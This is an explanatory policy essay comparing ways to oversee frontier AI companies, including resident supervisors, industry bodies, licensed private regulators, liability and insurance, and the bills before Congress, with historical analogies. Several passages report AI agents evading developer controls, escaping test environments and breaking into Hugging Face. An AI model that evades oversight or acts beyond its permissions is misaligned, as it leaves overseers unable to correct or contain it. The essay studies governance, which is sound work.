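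The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approval can fail. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second plane crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346.

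The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX and a number that justified doing so. Aviation also had an experienced regulator and agreed tests, and frontier AI has neither. Certifying the 737 MAX took about five years, whereas the hypothetical company in the earlier backlog example finishes a model every 8 weeks. An AI regulator working at that speed would depend on company staff even more than the FAA did.

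### Resident supervisors, as in banking

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each frontier company, paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop any of three things:

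- a training run above a set amount of computation
- the release of a model above a set level of capability
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment

If each step had a one-week limit, a stop would take at most three weeks. That is fast enough for many training runs, which last weeks or months. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in less than 13 hours, so a supervisor would also need the power to halt an agent before hearing the company's objections.

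AI companies could set up oversight by contract, without waiting for a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread about them and suspended or expelled those that failed. Laws later replaced this arrangement. But a contract is much weaker against a company that decides to leave, because the remaining members can only sue it or carry on without it, whereas a bank that defies its supervisor today can lose its licence.

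Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 even though its supervisor, FINMA, was watching it closely. FINMA says it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. But it had too few options between writing another letter and taking drastic measures. It could not fine the bank, and asked for that power after the collapse.

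An AI supervisor could easily end up in the same position. If its only real power were to halt a project worth billions of dollars, it would hesitate to do so, and the company would know that. Smaller powers, such as switching off one group of agents or limiting a project's compute for a week, would make its warnings more believable.

### An industry body, as in US securities

American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA.

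Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI in a July 2026 essay. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to an article in The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce the standards.

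The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The plan therefore follows the model of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but without a federal agency to supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA.

There is a good case for letting an industry police itself. The companies employ most of the experts and can pay for more, and they can agree on a new test faster than Congress can act. They also share a reputation, so a disaster at one company would bring restrictions on all of them. American nuclear operators reasoned this way after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors grade every plant, chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's own insurer considers the grades when setting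 premiums.

Even this body needed government backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators found in 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left. The institute's criticism had much more effect once the plant had stopped earning money.

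FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, shows how an industry body can fail to police its members. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many large stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. An SEC investigation found in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The SEC made it reorganise and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Under the current plan, nobody would have the power to order such changes at the Standards Authority.

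A company can also create its own overseer, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for the board, so the company can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by cutting off the money. The board's decisions on individual posts are binding, but its policy advice is not. Suzanne Nossel, a board member, drew on the board's experience in a September 2026 Just Security article about AI.

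In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. In 2025 it criticised Meta for loosening its rules on hateful speech hastily and outside its regular procedure. The board's funding made it independent, but Meta still controlled much of the information it saw and made the largest decisions itself. A similar board at an AI company could have binding power over a single release but no influence on how the company trains its models.

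### Licensed private regulators

Under another design, often called regulatory markets, the government sets the result it wants, such as a very low risk of a model escaping its developer's control. It licenses private firms to write and enforce detailed rules, and every AI company must hire one. Unlike an auditor, a private regulator could forbid a company from doing something. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United Nations panel lists this design among its options, and Amodei's June proposal allows a version of it for testing.

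Private firms licensed as regulators can pay higher salaries than a government and compete to find better methods, but they may instead compete to be lenient. If one regulator takes 4 weeks to review a model and another takes 12, a developer whose new model earns $1 billion a week gains $8 billion by choosing the faster one, far more than any likely difference in fees.

Something similar happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government formally recognised a few agencies and relied on their ratings in its own rules, while the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006.

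Assigning regulators to companies at random would remove much of this pressure, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The design reduces the number of experts a government must hire, but the government would still need enough expertise to notice a bad regulator and withdraw its licence.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead make companies pay for the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance. Nobody would need the government's permission to train a model, but an insurer might refuse to cover a reckless company. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has insured American boilers since 1866 and sends engineers to inspect them. Insuring and inspecting boilers worked well because they exploded often enough for insurers to learn the causes, and engineers could see corroded plates.

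Nuclear power in Japan is a closer comparison for a catastrophe. Operators there have unlimited liability, and the law required ¥120 billion of cover for a large site. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Tepco, the plant's owner, owed more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, about 1% of which was covered by the required amount. The government provided most of the money and took control of the company. This is the judgment-proof problem again, because even with unlimited liability, Tepco could not pay more than it owned.

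Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial answer in 2024, in which courts would add punitive damages for small accidents that came close to being disasters. Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does minor damage but has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Each time the minor version happened, the company would pay an extra $10 billion while it still had the money. That amount equals the expected cost of the disaster it had risked.

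The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind, since it did little damage but could have been much worse. A court would have to estimate how likely the worse outcome was, and experts disagree widely about that. Lawsuits also take years. Liability is therefore most useful alongside another design. Parekh reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they have followed the rules.

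### A name on each decision and a line drawn in advance

The proposals so far require a law or an agreement among competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose measures that one company could start alone. For each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and how, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. It would publish a summary naming the person responsible. It would also state publicly when it would stop, by listing the checks it must complete before its next major step.

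Agents would go in a register. Each would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. In a rough survey for a company that sells tools for controlling agents, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. Expiry dates would stop many of these, because nobody would renew an agent they had forgotten.

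To support starting small, the paper examines 50 older mechanisms, including referees, quarantine and recall orders, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the list includes only mechanisms that became established. Many other single rules presumably disappeared and left nothing to study.

Requiring people to sign for decisions also has a mixed record. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts personally. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first to be tried under that law, over a $2.7 billion fraud. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy, who said the others had hidden the fraud. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay $2.9 billion. Signing for a decision makes it harder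 for someone to avoid questions about it, but it doesn't prove what they knew.

A company can also change a limit it has set for itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise about training more capable models. Still, these measures cost little and reveal no technical secrets. If OpenAI had kept such a record, outsiders could now ask a particular person why the tests restarted in July.

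Requiring approval makes sense for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can undo it. A resident supervisor makes sense for training and internal use, which outsiders otherwise can't see. Insurance makes sense for accidents that are common enough for insurers to price.

| Design | Who sees | Who can stop | Who pays | How fast | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Regulator and its testers | Regulator, before release | Taxpayers or applicants | Months or years | It can't legally sell the model |
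| Resident supervisor | A team inside the company | Supervisor, for listed actions | A levy or common fund | Hours to weeks | It loses its licence, or merely breaks a contract |
| Industry body | The body's examiners | The body, if members let it | Members | Weeks | Expulsion, which matters if the law requires membership |
| Licensed private regulator | The firm the company hires | That firm, backed by government | The company | Weeks | It can't legally operate |
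| Liability and insurance | Insurers before, courts after | Insurers, by refusing compulsory cover | The company | Years, for a lawsuit | Courts can seize what it owns |
| Named person and published line | The public, in summary | The company itself | The company | At once | Bad publicity |

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation that combines several of these designs. Parekh's summaries give the details:

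1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept outside evaluators like those already working at Anthropic.
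4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh points out that the power to block training, combined with capability thresholds, comes close to a licence to train, which goes much further than Amodei's proposal in June. To pace development, he also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but he prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports his suggestion that CAISSI, the small federal testing centre, could decide when a pause is necessary. CAISSI plainly could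 not take on this role with its present budget.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the speed limit. If each model takes 8 weeks to build and the newest one always helps to build the next, a company completes 6.5 generations a year without a wait. Adding the wait to each cycle reduces that to between 2.5 and 3.1. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The wait would also give reviewers more time, though METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 60.

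A company could get around the rule by improving its models in small steps. If each new model were 10% better than the last and only a doubling triggered the wait, the company could release seven in a row without waiting. The law would have to count improvement since the last wait, not since the last model, and someone independent would have to measure it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). In the example above, 14 days would still allow 5.2 generations a year. The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although no incident had forced it to. Amodei said six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model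 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead, but Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, and the company can end it at any time.

### The bills in Congress

The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was much weaker. Politico obtained a draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, who would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

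The department would then have to persuade a federal court. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

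Under this bill, the government probably couldn't have stopped OpenAI's tests in June or July. The agents were evading controls, but nobody could have shown a judge an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security, escapes from test environments and automated research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. The November outline reverses the draft's position on those laws. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states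 can exceed.

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with Democratic support. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The list doesn't include a power to block a model. Hashim still considers the bill much stronger than Anthropic's, partly because it sets standards for evaluators. Both would override state laws on frontier AI.

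A third bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, appeared the same day. It would make companies build a way to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that their essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

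| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The release of a model that fails tests for four dangers | An agency, using outside tests |
| Amodei, November | A release or a training run | An agency, through a set procedure |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing, going by its listed requirements | – |
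| Lieu's bill | A running model, in certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security |
| OpenAI's November essay | Nothing specified | – |

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leader in the House has called AI regulation a top priority. Any bill will still need the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

### Rules that suit the companies they restrain

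David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning the rules would serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing but makers of small, specialised models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

He is right that the same compliance cost would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.07% of its revenue on it, at its third-quarter rate, while a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10%. But Amodei's outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and developing a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The objection is stronger against a fixed threshold, which would gradually cover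 smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

Large companies can also capture a law by making it too weak to restrain them. Anthropic's draft is closer to this kind of capture than to the kind Sacks describes, because it would have imposed modest duties and made it hard to block a model. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's explanation that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government that can't enforce the rules against anyone. That fear is understandable after how the Trump administration treated Anthropic, but it is also a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law.

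In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A pause would be less suspect if its terms could set the leader back more than its rivals. The 60- to 90-day wait partly does this, because it applies to significantly more capable models, which the leading company usually has first.

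### Models that nobody can recall

All of these designs assume that an identifiable company controls the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, an order to withdraw the model affects only the copies held by people who obey the law. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that an open model has no company where a supervisor could be placed, and they leave it to open-model developers to say what an independent challenge would look like.

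An overseer can intervene effectively only before a model's weights are published. Laws requiring approval before publication make this possible for developers in countries that have them, but a Chinese company could publish weights that Americans download the same day. Supervising the leading companies also mainly provides time before open models catch up.

### Officials who abuse the power to stop

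Amodei would allow a model to be blocked only for defined risks and through a set procedure, to guard against political abuse. Anthropic's draft went further by sending every case to court. A judge can restrain a vindictive official, but court review is likely too slow to stop an AI agent that spreads through a network overnight.

American judges can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, which lets them act quickly without settling the dispute. The order normally expires after 14 days. An AI agency could have a similar power to halt a model for two weeks, and would need a court's approval to extend the halt. If the agency abused this power, the company would lose two weeks, the same delay Anthropic has chosen for itself. Repeated orders could still do serious damage, so the law would have to bar the agency from issuing a second order on the same evidence.

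### What agreement between countries would require

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other far more than most AI companies do, but in the 1987 INF Treaty they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. Inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019.

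Missiles were easier to inspect than AI because people could count them and nobody could copy them like computer files. The closest equivalent in AI is specialised chips, since frontier companies need huge numbers of them in large data centres that use a lot of power. An agreement on chips would have to establish where they are and what they are used for.

Verifying a chip's location is the easier part. The chip could answer a signal from a trusted computer, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. Each chip would need a secret key that nobody could extract and move to another machine.

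Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the snapshots matched. This would require secure hardware that both sides trusted and inspectors who could read the records without stealing the model. The many chips already in use without these features would need another method, such as guards and cameras.

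A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a treaty's limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years to block models with the same performance.

China has its own reason to refuse a chip register, because the register would reveal any chips that Chinese companies had obtained despite American export controls. Amodei wants to keep those controls and also coordinate with China on safety. Both aims may be sensible, but each makes the other harder to achieve.

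In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. For a hotline to work, both governments must agree on what counts as an incident and learn of incidents quickly. In July, OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so even with a hotline, American officials might have had nothing to report during that week.

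Proposals for a coordinated slowdown need more than this. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and Hassabis has endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control, but neither proposal includes an inspectorate. *AI 2040*, a plan published by the AI Futures Project, has countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home, though the group now thinks starting with domestic rules may be better. Any slowdown would also need a measure of capability that rivals accept, and pretraining loss alone is not enough.

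The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, proposed a halt in a 2025 draft treaty. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require countries to monitor clusters of more than 16 leading chips. It would need nearly universal membership, inspectors in thousands of buildings, and a way to decide when research could safely resume. Few governments would accept it unless they already believed the danger was extreme.

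Bank supervision is a more modest model. Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions set common standards through the Basel Committee. Each country enforces the standards itself, so none has to admit foreign inspectors or reveal its secrets to a rival. AI supervisors could work the same way, but most countries, including the United States, would first have to create them.
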